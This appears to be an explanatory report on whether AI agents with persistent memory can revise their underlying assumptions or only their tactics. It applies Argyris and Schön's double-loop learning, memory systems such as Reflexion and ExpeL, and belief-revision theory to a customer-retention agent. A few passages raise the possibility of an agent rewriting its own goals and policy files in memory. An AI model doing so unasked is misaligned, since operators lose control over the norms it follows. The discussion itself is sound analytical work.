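# Can AI agents with memory revise their operating assumptions, or only their tactics?

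## What is the difference between changing a tactic and changing an assumption?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads a request, uses a tool such as a database search or an email program, gets the result back as text, and picks the next step. Many agents now also keep notes from one task to the next, so they can in principle learn from experience without the model itself being retrained. An agent may get better at what it is already doing, or it may discover that what it is doing is based on a wrong assumption. Management theorists have studied this difference in human organisations since the 1970s. Applying their work to agents is a matter of interpretation, but their distinction is a good place to start.

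Suppose a telephone company uses an agent to handle cancellations. Its instructions are to keep as many customers as possible, and it can look up accounts, offer discounts and book repair visits. Customers are leaving because faults take weeks to fix and nobody returns their calls. The agent offers a customer a discount, but the customer leaves anyway. It tries a warmer tone with the next customer, then states the saving per year instead of per month, then moves the offer to the start of the conversation. Some wordings work slightly better than others, and the agent records which. It makes all these changes on the assumption that customers leave because of the price, and more rewording will not test that assumption.

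The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and results. The *scratchpad* holds the agent's working notes during one task or session, such as "customer declined the first offer". *Persistent memory* consists of notes, records or files that remain after a session ends and that the harness gives to the agent again later, such as a file of wordings that worked. A *tactic* is a particular action or method chosen to reach a goal, such as each new wording of the support agent's offer. An *operating assumption* is a belief about the world, or a norm, that many tactics depend on. A *norm* is a goal, standard or limit that determines what counts as success or as acceptable conduct. The support agent has at least two operating assumptions: the belief that price drives cancellations, and the norm of keeping as many customers as possible. Its rewordings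 are *surface fixes*, changes of tactic that leave a faulty operating assumption in place.

Here, the agent "believes" that price is the problem when its actions make sense only if that is true, or when its notes include that claim. The word implies nothing about the model's inner life.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed their theory in *Theory in Practice* (1974) and *Organizational Learning* (1978). Its basic unit is a theory of action, which *Organizational Learning II* (1996) states in general form: if you intend to produce consequence C in situation S, do A. A theory of action also includes the values that make C desirable and the assumptions that make it plausible that A will produce C. For the support agent, S is a customer asking to cancel, C is the customer staying, and A is a discount. The value is a high number of customers, and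 the assumption is that customers leave because of price.

In the 1974 book, "governing variables" take the place of the values. *Chris Argyris*, an article on the education site infed, describes these as the dimensions that people try to keep within acceptable limits. One action usually affects several of them, so people trade them off against each other.

Learning starts with an error, which Argyris and Schön define as any mismatch between what someone expected and what happened. They distinguish the error from the mistake that caused it. In one of their examples, a telephone network breaks down, and engineers trace the fault to the software and improve their software tests. Further inquiry may show that the engineers' own efforts to improve the network's performance had made the software more complex and so more likely to fail, in which case better testing would not be enough. The breakdown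 is the error in both explanations, but the mistake behind it is different. Losing a customer could likewise result from a badly worded discount or from a wrong theory of why customers leave.

In single-loop learning, people respond to an error by changing what they do but not their governing values. In double-loop learning, they change the values too. The 1978 book, which *Chris Argyris* quotes at length, describes double-loop learning in terms of an organisation's "underlying norms, policies and objectives". The standard example is a thermostat, which Argyris (1991) used in *Teaching Smart People How to Learn*. A thermostat that turns on the heat whenever the room falls below 68 degrees is doing single-loop learning. If it could ask why it was set to 68, and then explore whether another temperature would heat the room more economically, it would be doing double-loop learning.

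Unlike a thermostat, which has one setting, an organisation has many norms that can conflict. Argyris and Schön discussed a chemical firm that set up a research division in order to grow. The division produced technologies that did not fit the business. To profit from them, the firm would have had to move from intermediate materials into consumer products, with unfamiliar marketing and much shorter product lives. But its managers also believed, perhaps without ever saying so, that the company's affairs should be predictable. Making the division more efficient would only have worsened this conflict between growth and predictability. The managers might settle it by a show of power, which Argyris and Schön did not count as learning. They might find a kind of research that served the existing lines of business, which would be a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem.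 Or they might ask why they had adopted that standard of growth, and which kinds of predictability mattered and to whom, and then revise the norms.

In the 1996 book, a change of *assumptions* still counts as single-loop learning as long as the values stay the same. By that standard, the support agent would still be doing single-loop learning if it worked out that poor service drives people away and switched from discounts to repair visits, because it would be pursuing the same retention target. But the same chapter includes the remark that double-loop learning "depends on questioning one's own assumptions and behavior", and many readers have understood the term in that looser sense.

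The looser sense is more useful for agents. A false belief in persistent memory can make many related tactics fail, much as a bad norm can, and in both cases the solution is to correct the belief or norm itself. So this report uses "double-loop learning" in agents to mean correcting an error by changing the operating assumption behind a tactic, whether that assumption is a belief or a norm. This usage deliberately departs from the 1996 definition.

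| What changes | In the support example | Argyris and Schön, 1996 | As applied to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The agent rewords the discount | Single-loop | Single-loop |
| Belief | The agent stops treating price as the cause and books repairs | Single-loop | Double-loop |
| Norm | Fair treatment of leavers replaces maximum retention as the goal | Double-loop | Double-loop |

The wider usage has a drawback: it gives two very different events the same name. A company will normally be glad if its agent corrects a false belief about customers, but may be much less glad if the agent rewrites its own goals. The bottom two rows therefore have to be distinguished again wherever safety is at stake.

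### The debt to Ashby

The two loops come from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In a footnote, Argyris and Schön credited the distinction to *Design for a Brain* by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who wanted to explain how a nervous system could come to behave adaptively by purely mechanical means. Ashby supposed that an organism has a few essential variables, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits. An inner loop between the organism and its environment deals with ordinary disturbances. According to the blog Artificial Human Companions, the outer loop is a separate mechanism that acts when an essential variable leaves its range, picking new ways of behaving at random until the variable returns. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby's work, links this arrangement to frequent small shocks to the main variables and occasional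 step changes in the underlying parameters.

Argyris and Schön borrowed Ashby's idea of an outer loop but changed it in two ways. They replaced his blind search with an inquiry by people who reflect on what they want. They also let the second loop change the goal, as in the thermostat analogy, where it changes the setting, whereas Ashby's organism reorganises itself to keep its essential variables within fixed limits. An agent that gave up its theory about prices to meet an unchanged retention target would arguably be closer to Ashby's outer loop than to double-loop learning as the 1996 book defines it.

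In Ashby's version, the outer loop starts only when an essential variable goes out of range. If the discounts keep just enough customers for the retention figure to stay acceptable, the outer loop does not start, however wrong the theory behind the discounts is.

### What people say and what they do

Argyris and Schön's other main distinction is between *espoused theory*, the rules someone claims to follow, and *theory-in-use*, the rules their behaviour shows they follow. People asked how they would act in some situation generally give their espoused theory, often unaware that it differs from what they do. *Organizational Learning II* treats theory-in-use as something an observer must construct from a pattern of behaviour. It allows that several theories may fit the same pattern, and treats each as a hypothesis to test through further observation.

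In the same book, a lesson counts as learning only if it changes behaviour and also enters the organisation's shared understandings or its files, procedures and other records. An insight that never changes behaviour is only a potential for learning. If only one employee holds the insight, the organisation loses it when that employee leaves, even if it had changed behaviour.

Argyris and Schön's ideas can easily be applied to agents, though this mapping is an interpretation and not one they proposed. Suppose the support agent's memory file contains the line "find out why the customer is unhappy before offering anything", but the transcripts show it offering a discount in its second message every time. The line is the agent's espoused theory, and the discount is evidence of its theory-in-use. If the agent works out in its scratchpad that service is the problem, but the harness deletes the scratchpad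 at the end of the session, the company loses that knowledge, as a firm does when the only employee who understood a problem resigns.

### Why people avoid the second loop

Argyris studied management consultants for fifteen years, having expected them to be good at learning. In one case, a manager called a meeting to review a project that had gone reasonably well but, he thought, not well enough. He brought in an outside consultant whom the team trusted and invited criticism of himself, which the team gave for about three hours. When he then asked what they might have done differently themselves, they blamed the clients and the managers, and the best suggestion any of them could offer was to "promise less" next time. Argyris attributed this to the way they reasoned rather than to a bad attitude, since they sincerely wanted to improve. They made claims about other people's motives and never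 tested them, so nothing could show the claims to be wrong.

Argyris thought such reasoning came from a common theory-in-use, which he and Schön called Model I. Its governing values are to stay in unilateral control, win, suppress negative feelings, and be as rational as possible. He thought its purpose was to avoid embarrassment and threat. They recommended an alternative, Model II, which rests on valid information, free and informed choice, and internal commitment to the choices people make. People who follow it back their judgements with observable evidence and invite others to test them. According to *Chris Argyris*, most people say they follow something like Model II when asked, but almost all the participants in Argyris's studies acted on Model I.

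In organisations, Model I becomes entrenched as "defensive routines", habits and policies that spare people embarrassment but also keep them from finding its causes. Argyris and Schön gave the example of a chief executive who tells subordinates to take risks and also to keep out of trouble. The message is inconsistent, the executive acts as if it were not, and nobody may discuss either the inconsistency or the ban on discussing it. They also followed the head of information technology at an electronics firm, whose chief executive had complained of high costs and poor service. His staff blamed the line managers. He thought his staff were behaving like babies but didn't tell them, and when asked later, some of them guessed his thoughts almost word for word. The firm eventually fired him and put a tougher manager in charge. Within months of that first complaint, the chief executive faced the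 same pattern between the research and finance departments, and again responded by getting tough on costs. In the terms used for agents, both responses were surface fixes.

Only part of this explanation clearly applies to a language model. Most of it depends on people avoiding embarrassment, and there is no good reason to assume that a support agent feels any. The theory of defensive routines therefore doesn't predict that agents will avoid the second loop. But an agent can still make untested attributions, which don't require feelings. If it records each lost customer as "price-sensitive, discount too small" and never asks customers why they are leaving, its records will keep supporting the price theory. The people who run the agent can also pass on their own defensive routines. For example, a company gives its agent a mixed message if it tells the agent to solve customers' problems but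 judges it only on cancellations avoided.

### How experience can entrench an error

Organisations can stick with bad ideas even when nobody is being defensive. Levitt and March (1988) traced this to experience itself in *Organizational Learning*, a sociology review article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Organizational learning*, they argued that organisations turn the outcomes of past experience into routines that guide what they do. This works well when the past is a good guide, but Levitt and March named two ways it goes wrong.

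One obstacle is the competency trap. As Argyris and Schön retell the idea, success leads an organisation to keep a familiar pattern after the conditions that made it work have gone. They cite General Motors, IBM and Digital Equipment Corporation as firms that kept a successful strategy until it began to fail. Practice makes the familiar pattern harder to abandon. Suppose the support agent has notes from hundreds of conversations about discounts and none about repairs. Its first attempts to arrange a repair will probably be clumsy and may well keep fewer customers than its practised discount offers. If so, a fair comparison of results will favour the discount.

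The other is superstitious learning, in which people assume one event caused another because it came first. For example, managers introduce a new policy, profits rise because the whole market has improved, and the managers credit the policy. According to Argyris and Schön, March explained that managers like such lessons because they support the flattering belief that managers are in control. An agent can make the same error without that motive. Some customers who accept a discount would have stayed anyway, and if the agent logs each of them as a success for the discount, its memory will fill with entries that record events accurately but are misleading about their cause.

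Both mechanisms require only a learner that stores outcomes and acts on what it has stored, which fairly describes an agent with persistent memory. They are therefore more plausible explanations for agents' failures than defensive routines are, though experiments are needed to show whether agents fail in these ways.

### Criticisms, and what is left

The most serious difficulty with the theory is that single-loop and double-loop learning are hard to tell apart. Argyris and Schön conceded much of this themselves, writing of "zones of ambiguity" between the two. Some norms are central to an organisation and others peripheral, but changing either kind counts as double-loop learning, whether the change is a new quality standard for one product or a new idea of what the company is for. The classification can also depend on which part of the organisation is considered. When a bank speeds up paper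 processing in one division, that is single-loop learning for the division, but it may lead the bank to change the norms by which it judges all its divisions. Inquiry can also begin as single-loop learning and end as double-loop learning, as when managers reorganise for efficiency and find that the new structure works only if they learn to tolerate open dissent.

The evidence is the other weak point. *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates did the vast bulk of the research on the two models, and that he offered no reason why most people espouse Model II. *Organizational Learning II* refers to findings from nearly 6,000 people around the world, but these mainly document the *failure* to learn. They provide little evidence of how often organisations manage the second loop, or whether they do better afterwards. The method is also somewhat circular. If a consultant protests that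 the clients really were closed-minded, Argyris's account treats the protest as more defensive reasoning, so it is difficult to see what a participant could say that would count against the theory. Other scholars have done little to fill the gap. Lipshitz, writing in 2000 and quoted by the management site Innovative Human Capital, observed that scholars often cite Argyris and Schön but seldom engage with their ideas in depth.

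The term "double-loop learning" also doesn't imply improvement. Argyris and Schön said explicitly that the new values may be no better than the old, and that only a close look at the particular case can show whether they are.

So the theory is a poor basis for predicting how often people or agents will revise an assumption, but it is better for describing what changed and what did not. Some of its difficulties are also smaller with agents than with people. An observer can compare everything in an agent's memory with a complete log of what it did, which Argyris could never do with a consultant. The observer can also put the same agent in the same situation many times. The ambiguity about levels remains, but it is manageable if the observer names the assumption in question beforehand. In the support case, that might be the agent's theory of why people leave, the retention target in its instructions,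 or the company's decision to judge the service by cancellations at all. The agent may be unable to change the last two.

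## Where does an agent keep its assumptions, and which can it rewrite?

Whether an agent can revise an assumption depends partly on where the assumption is stored. The support agent's theory about prices could come from four places. Its *model weights*, the numbers that training sets inside the language model, may make it likely to assume that people cancel services to save money. The *operator*, the company that deploys the agent, may have written the theory into the instructions. The agent's persistent memory may contain the note "price-sensitive, discount too small". Or the agent may have formed the theory a minute ago in its *context*, all the text the model receives at a given step, including the scratchpad.

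| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer, through further training | Slowly, outside normal use | Not directly |
| Operator's instructions | The operator | As soon as the operator edits them | Yes |
| Persistent memory | The agent, if the harness allows it, and the operator | Between tasks, or during one | Yes |
| Current context | The agent, the customer, the tools and the harness | At every step | Yes, if the harness keeps a log |

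The weights are the slowest layer to change. *Memento 2* (Jun Wang, 2025), a mathematical study of agents that learn through memory, treats them as frozen, but adds in a footnote that developers may still update them on a much slower timescale. A note in memory can, however, override an expectation that comes from the weights. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ALFWorld, a text game in which agents do household chores. An agent without memory looked for a pan in drawers, on countertops and in cabinets, and ran out of time. An agent with memory had a rule about considering what an item is for, and it went straight to the stove. Both agents had the same weights, so deleting the rule would presumably bring the old habit back. Zhao and colleagues found this case by reading transcripts, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

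Instructions and memory are less separate than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a directory of files in which the agent can create, edit and delete text. The developer controls where the files are stored and how the software handles each request. In the documentation's example, the directory holds a file of customer service guidelines and another of refund policies. These are norms, and the agent can rewrite them as easily as its own notes unless the developer blocks such edits. The later discussion of correcting agents covers who should have permission to make them.

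### How a memory loop works

Most of the memory systems described here either build on Reflexion or compare themselves with it. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, divided the work into three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a short note on what went wrong. In one of their ALFWorld runs, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp:

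1. *Act.* The agent found a mug on desk 1, which also had a lamp on it. It then walked to desk 2 and tried to use the lamp from there.
2. *Get feedback.* The game replied "Nothing happens", and the attempt failed.
3. *Reflect.* The agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp first, and planned to go to desk 1.
4. *Write.* The harness added this reflection to memory, which held at most the last three.
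5. *Retrieve.* On the next attempt, the harness put the reflection into the model's context.
6. *Act again.* The agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp.

With this loop, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. It did much worse on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They concluded that Reflexion could not solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration.

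Reflexion's notes help an agent retry the same task. ExpeL was an early attempt to carry lessons from one task to another. It stores records of what happened (*raw experience*) and short lessons drawn from them (*condensed experience*). The agent first practises on training tasks. A model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes, and edits a list of rules. It can add a rule, reword one, or vote for or against one. Each rule starts with a count of two, gains a point when the model rewords or supports it, loses one when the model votes against it, and is deleted at zero. In the test stage, the agent gets the whole list plus records of similar tasks it completed successfully. On ALFWorld, this raised its success rate from 40% to 59%.

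*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025) uses an adaptive memory for "test-time learning", which means learning while the model is in use rather than in a separate practice stage. *ReasoningBank* (2025) distils lessons about strategy from both successes and failures, and has the agent attempt a task several times so that it can learn from contrasting results. Anthropic's file-based tool is less structured than any of these. The harness instructs the agent to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, and the agent decides most of the rest.

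More elaborate memory does not always help. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems using GPT-4.1 mini as the acting model. An agent without memory completed 75% of ALFWorld tasks and 30% of WebShop purchases. ExpeL and ReasoningBank both reached about 85% on ALFWorld, but only 18% and 26% on WebShop. Reflexion did worse than the agent without memory on ALFWorld (65%) and better on WebShop (45%), the reverse of what its inventors had found. The value of a memory design seems to depend a good deal on the task and the model.

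### Where an assumption could come into question

An agent could question an assumption at several points in this loop, but in Reflexion it normally gets the chance only after something has gone wrong. In one version of the ALFWorld experiments, the harness started a reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result more than three times, or had taken more than 30 actions. Neither this trigger nor Ashby's outer loop would prompt the support agent to reconsider its price theory as long as discounts kept enough customers.

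Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Positive Experience Reflection for Agents in Interactive Text Environments*, had their agent reflect after successes too. With GPT-4o, it averaged 54.6 on a set of simulated science tasks, compared with 45.3 for Reflexion. But after a success, the agent had to work out why its approach had succeeded and what it could generalise. If the support agent did this, it would collect reasons why discounts work.

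The feedback also has to contain enough information. Shinn and colleagues tested this on 50 hard programming problems. The model alone solved 60%, and the full Reflexion loop, in which the agent writes and runs its own tests, solved 68%. When they removed the tests but kept the reflections, the figure fell to 52%. The agent could no longer tell whether its program was correct, so it kept making changes, some of them harmful.

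Reflection is the most obvious point at which an agent could question an assumption, but the usual prompts only partly encourage this. *ReflectEvo* (2025) reproduces a typical one, which tells the model to "diagnose a possible reason for failure" and then devise a new high-level plan. A similar prompt in *RSMeM* (2026), which concerns agents that work with remote-sensing data, adds an instruction to focus on "actionable, question-specific fixes". Neither prompt requires the agent to test its reason, look for a premise that several failed attempts shared, or consider whether the measure of success is right. The prompts probably focus on plans because the designers wanted the next attempt to succeed, and a plan is the most direct way to achieve that.

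An agent can reflect on a failure without identifying the faulty assumption behind it, as a sample reflection in *Reflexion* shows. The agent had to name the role in the sitcom *'Allo 'Allo!* for which an actor from the film *Grown-Ups* was best known. It found the film's cast list, but then looked up Gorden Kaye, the sitcom's star, who was not on that list, and gave his role. In its reflection, the agent blamed a failed search for the show's title and recommended looking up Kaye, which it had just done. It did not mention its mistaken assumption that Kaye was the actor in question. On the retry, it looked up Sam Kelly, who was on the cast list, and answered correctly.

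In the other case, the question was which profession two writers had in common. The agent answered "novelist and screenwriter", which was wrong, then "novelist", which was right. The agent did name an assumption in its reflection, writing that it had "incorrectly assumed that they both had the same profession". But the writers did share a profession, and the agent's mistake was to credit both of them with screenwriting. Both agents succeeded on the second attempt despite recording a false diagnosis, so a successful retry is weak evidence that the agent understood its error. Later experiments address whether agents use their written lessons at all.

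When an agent writes to memory, the system's rules determine whether an old belief can ever be removed. *Meta-Policy Reflexion* (Wu and Qu, 2025) turns reflections into lasting rules, but its formula for updating memory only adds rules to the existing set. ExpeL can remove a rule, but its prompt reserves negative votes for rules that contradict or duplicate *other rules* and does not list rules that contradict new evidence. The vote count also favours rules the agent learned early, since a rule with five votes in its favour needs seven against before it is removed. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to keep its files "up-to-date, coherent and organized", but as an optional remedy for clutter.

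*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reflection as reading records of particular events and writing a general lesson from them. Its example is an agent that fails a coding problem three times and notes that it keeps forgetting about empty lists. If the harness keeps the lesson but discards the records, as Reflexion largely does between attempts, the agent can't later check whether the lesson was justified.

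Zhu and colleagues go further than most in separating beliefs from tactics. Their system stores facts about how the environment works separately from strategies, workflows and skills. One such fact is that an agent can clean an object at the sink without turning on the tap. Every entry has a score,

f = (s + 1) / (u + 2),

where u is the number of times the agent has used the entry and s is the number of those tasks that succeeded. A new entry starts at 0.5, and the system deletes entries whose scores fall too low after enough use. This gives the agent a way to drop a false belief, but only if the belief makes tasks fail. Suppose the entry "customers leave because of price" is in the support agent's context for ten conversations, and seven of the customers stay for unrelated reasons. The entry scores 8/12, or about 0.67. That is superstitious learning in numerical form. And once a fact has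 enough uses and a score of at least 0.5, the system stops generating new facts for that type of task, so a better theory of why customers leave might never get into the library. The designers had a sensible reason for this, which was to spend effort where the library was weakest, but it could create a competency trap.

The agent has the least opportunity to question the norm. In Reflexion, the evaluator determines what counts as success, and the agent's notes do not affect that standard. Jun Wang's model makes this separation explicit by treating the reward function as part of the problem's definition, so that memory affects only how the agent pursues reward. He proves that the agent's behaviour converges on the best possible as its memory covers more situations, provided that its feedback is informative and that consulting memory does not make its choices worse. For the support agent, this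 would mean finding the best way to meet the retention target, however bad the target was. Such an agent can do only single-loop learning by Argyris and Schön's 1996 definition, though by the wider definition used here it can still do double-loop learning about beliefs.

### Organisational learning theory applied to AI

Three works apply theories of learning in organisations and professions to AI. One of them, *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023), starts from Schön's argument that in practice professionals have to construct problems from confusing situations. Lewis and Sarkadi combine this with David Kolb's learning cycle, in which people have an experience, evaluate it, form abstract concepts and then test those concepts. They find the last two stages missing from common AI designs and sketch an architecture that would include them. They wrote in April 2023, a month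 after Reflexion appeared, and their criticism that mainstream AI had no capacity for reflection now looks too sweeping. Their emphasis on testing new concepts is still relevant, because the standard prompts still leave that step out.

In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) cite Argyris and Schön and observe that organisations often respond to an AI system's mistake by adding another prohibition, such as a guardrail or an instruction to escalate similar cases. In their example, a system follows a policy of empathising with upset customers before discussing solutions, and annoys a customer who only wants to know the refund amount. The lesson that the system misjudged what kind of help the customer needed is more useful than "empathy was wrong", because it identifies something to check next time. Li and Zhao then ask whether the organisation can explain a failure with the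 factors it already considers. If so, it may need only to adjust a threshold, and if not, it needs a new factor. For the support agent, "offer a larger discount" adjusts a threshold, while "find out whether the customer has an unrepaired fault" adds a factor. Li and Zhao propose this method for others to implement and test.

In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Zilong Wang (2026) studies teams of people and AI agents. Wang distinguishes between doing the work, changing how the team does it, and changing how the team evaluates such changes. For example, a software team might assign a piece of code to a reviewer, change the rule for assigning reviewers, or change how it samples cases to judge that rule. The paper mentions double-loop learning in a single sentence.

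Unlike the other two, this paper has results, but they come from simulations of decision rules. In a stable environment, a team that kept all its evidence earned slightly more per task than one that discarded it, 0.480 against 0.452. When the simulation reversed which workflow was best, the old evidence slowed the team's adaptation. After a reversal, also being able to replace the evaluation method helped teams that had kept all their evidence and hurt teams that had discarded theirs. These results support Levitt and March's point that experience can entrench an error, but they don't show how a language model would behave. The criterion of success stayed fixed, so the simulated teams never revised a norm.

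None of the three works tests whether an agent built on a language model can revise an operating assumption. Most of the relevant experiments come from research on other questions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), for example, has a coding scheme that comes close to Argyris and Schön's distinction without using their terms. It labels a step "retry" if the agent repeats a failed method or tries a superficial variant that "preserves the failed assumption", and "revise" if the agent changes the method to get past the obstacle.

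### How far the analogy goes

Agents have no career or face to protect, but they can show a rigidity like that of Argyris's consultants for other reasons.

Agents can keep a wrong assumption because they rely on their own notes. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, focusing on 16 ALFWorld tasks in which at least half of the later reflections nearly duplicated earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks mentioned the right object. In the most striking case, the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game restated the correct task before every attempt. Giving its own notes more weight than those instructions would be enough to make an agent repeat this error.

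To test whether the notes were causing the failures, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with an empty memory each time. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, after previously needing seven and eight attempts. It failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so its notes were not the only obstacle there. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile, since it reports an average of 7.6 attempts to solve these tasks with memory but counts none of them as solved within ten. The evidence that false notes caused failure therefore comes from two tasks and an old model. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object every time but solved only the same two tasks.

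Pretrained habits are another possible cause. The agent that looked for a pan in the drawers was following a general expectation about kitchens, and had no notes that could have misled it. *TEC* (2026), a collection of records of people solving problems by trial and error, compares attempts to answer who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". A person realised after one failure that they had misinterpreted the question, and answered correctly on the second attempt. An agent using a web browser stayed fixed on its approach until the fifth attempt, and a model without tools failed all five times. This single question can only illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show whether the fixation came from the model's training or from its earlier attempts.

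The framing of the task can have the same effect. If the only feedback is pass or fail, the agent has to guess at the cause, and a prompt that demands a quick diagnosis encourages it to guess confidently. Dixit and colleagues found that 56% of the repetitive reflections on WebShop described the failure, for instance as clicking on the wrong item, without saying which requirement the item had failed to meet. On ALFWorld, which simulates household chores and gives pass-or-fail feedback, reflections became repetitive on 32% of the tasks that needed reflection. The figure was 17% for programming problems, where a failed test shows what went wrong. Programming differs from household chores in other ways, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference.

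Defensiveness can still affect agents through the people around them. Li and Zhao point out that employees may hide what they know about failures, especially if the organisation keeps a permanent record with names attached. An agent that learns from such records will have incomplete information about failures, for much the same reasons Argyris gave.

His remedy, backing judgements with evidence that others can check, may carry over to agents better than his explanation does. Dixit and colleagues tried something similar by requiring the agent to quote the exact action that failed, and the game's response, before naming a cause. With this change, the agent solved the same two tasks on the first attempt as it had with an empty memory, and still failed the other 14.

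## How can an observer tell a revised assumption from another surface fix?

When a support agent loses a customer, it may have worded its offer badly, or its theory about prices may be wrong. A side condition may also have failed, for instance if the customer had signed with a competitor before the call. If the agent then changes something, an observer can't tell from the failure alone whether it changed the right thing.

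Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a hypothesis yields a prediction only in combination with many other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives Uranus and Mercury as examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. According to *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), the astronomer Le Verrier, who had helped to find Neptune, died convinced that Vulcan existed, and many others reported seeing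 it.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all beliefs. He argued that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, though in practice they prefer to make a few small changes to the least central ones. Larry Laudan replied that Quine had shown only that this is possible, and that ordinary principles of good reasoning rule out most of the ways to save a belief. Quine's defenders answer that people could revise those principles too, because they are themselves beliefs. That answer is weaker for an agent whose harness fixes the rules for adding and deleting notes, because the agent usually can't change them.

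### Which beliefs should go first?

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant formal theory of belief revision in 1985, and it is known by their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, together with everything that follows from them. *Expansion* (K + p) adds a sentence p. *Contraction* (K ÷ p) removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest. *Revision* (K * p) adds p while keeping the set consistent, and it combines the other two:

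K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Before the support agent can accept that most customers leave because of poor service (p), it has to remove whatever implies that this is false (¬p, or "not p"), including its belief that most leave because of price.

There are usually several ways to carry out a contraction. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *entrenchment*, meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and giving up the least entrenched first. A general law normally outranks a single fact because it explains more. The price theory explains hundreds of the support agent's notes, so it outranks the belief that one customer read the offer. Under both Quine's account and AGM, an observer should therefore expect a surface fix after one failure. Such a fix is often sensible, but it becomes suspicious when the failures continue.

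*From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, lists among the criticisms of AGM that its original postulates do not specify how a revision should depend on earlier ones. Later theorists have proposed additional postulates for repeated change, but they disagree about which are adequate.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why reading an agent's memory may not be enough. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that the Liberal MP Ms Smith will vote for it. Abe holds these as separate beliefs, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob does not. The support agent could hold its rule "offer a discount first" in either way. If the agent derives the rule from the price theory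 each time, the rule will disappear with the theory, but if the agent has stored the rule as a separate entry, it may keep following it long after giving up the theory.

### The discount example in numbers

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI systems predict the effects of their actions, describes a hypothetical case very similar to the support agent's. An agent predicts that a discount will keep 70% of the customers who threaten to cancel, but over 50 conversations it keeps only 20%. The transcripts show that most of these customers are frustrated with the service.

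Bayes' rule can show how quickly such an agent should lose confidence. Suppose customers leave either because of price, in which case a discount works 70% of the time, or because of service, in which case it works 20% of the time. The discount then fails with probability 0.3 under the price theory and 0.8 under the service theory. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the price theory by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each success by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Suppose the agent is initially 95% confident in the price theory, which is odds of 19 to 1. That starting point is invented and does not come from Chu and colleagues.

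| Failures in a row | Odds for the price theory | Belief in the price theory | Belief if the agent explains away every failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 7.1 to 1 | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.38 to 1 | 27% | 95% |

After two failures, a reasonable agent might still offer discounts even though its confidence has fallen by more than 20 points. An observer who watched only its actions would see no change.

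Ten conversations at the example's rate, with two successes and eight failures, would lower the belief to about 8%. All 50 would lower the odds to roughly 1 in 20 billion, but that figure isn't reliable because the calculation assumes that one of the two theories is exactly right and that the conversations are independent. It also uses the same conversations both to set the service theory's 20% and as evidence for that theory.

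The last column of the table describes an agent that records a separate excuse for every failure: one customer was in a hurry, another had already signed elsewhere, and a third misread the offer. Any of these would make the discount fail whether or not price was the problem. If the agent is sure of its excuse, the failure is equally likely on both theories, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds are still 19 to 1 after 40 failures. If it also counts its successes as evidence for its theory, it will become *more* confident. The ten successes among the 50 conversations would raise its odds to about 5 million to 1, even though the full record should have led it to reject the theory.

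Some excuses are reasonable, and Gershman, a psychologist, uses a formula to show how much blame they can absorb. Let h be the central belief, a the side condition, and d an observation that could not occur if both were true. If d affects h only by ruling out that combination, then

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) / (1 − P(a | h) × P(h)).

To simplify, suppose a discount always works on a price-sensitive customer who reads the offer. If the agent is 95% sure of the price theory and 50% sure that the customer read the offer, a failure lowers its belief in the theory to about 90%. If it was 90% sure that the customer read the offer, its belief falls to about 66%. The belief stays at 95% only if the agent was already certain that the customer had not read the offer. So a strong belief can survive many failures without any irrational motive to protect it, but each failure should weaken it at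 least slightly. An observer can check whether log entries from before the failure support each excuse, and can consider how likely it is that 40 customers out of 50 had unrelated reasons to refuse.

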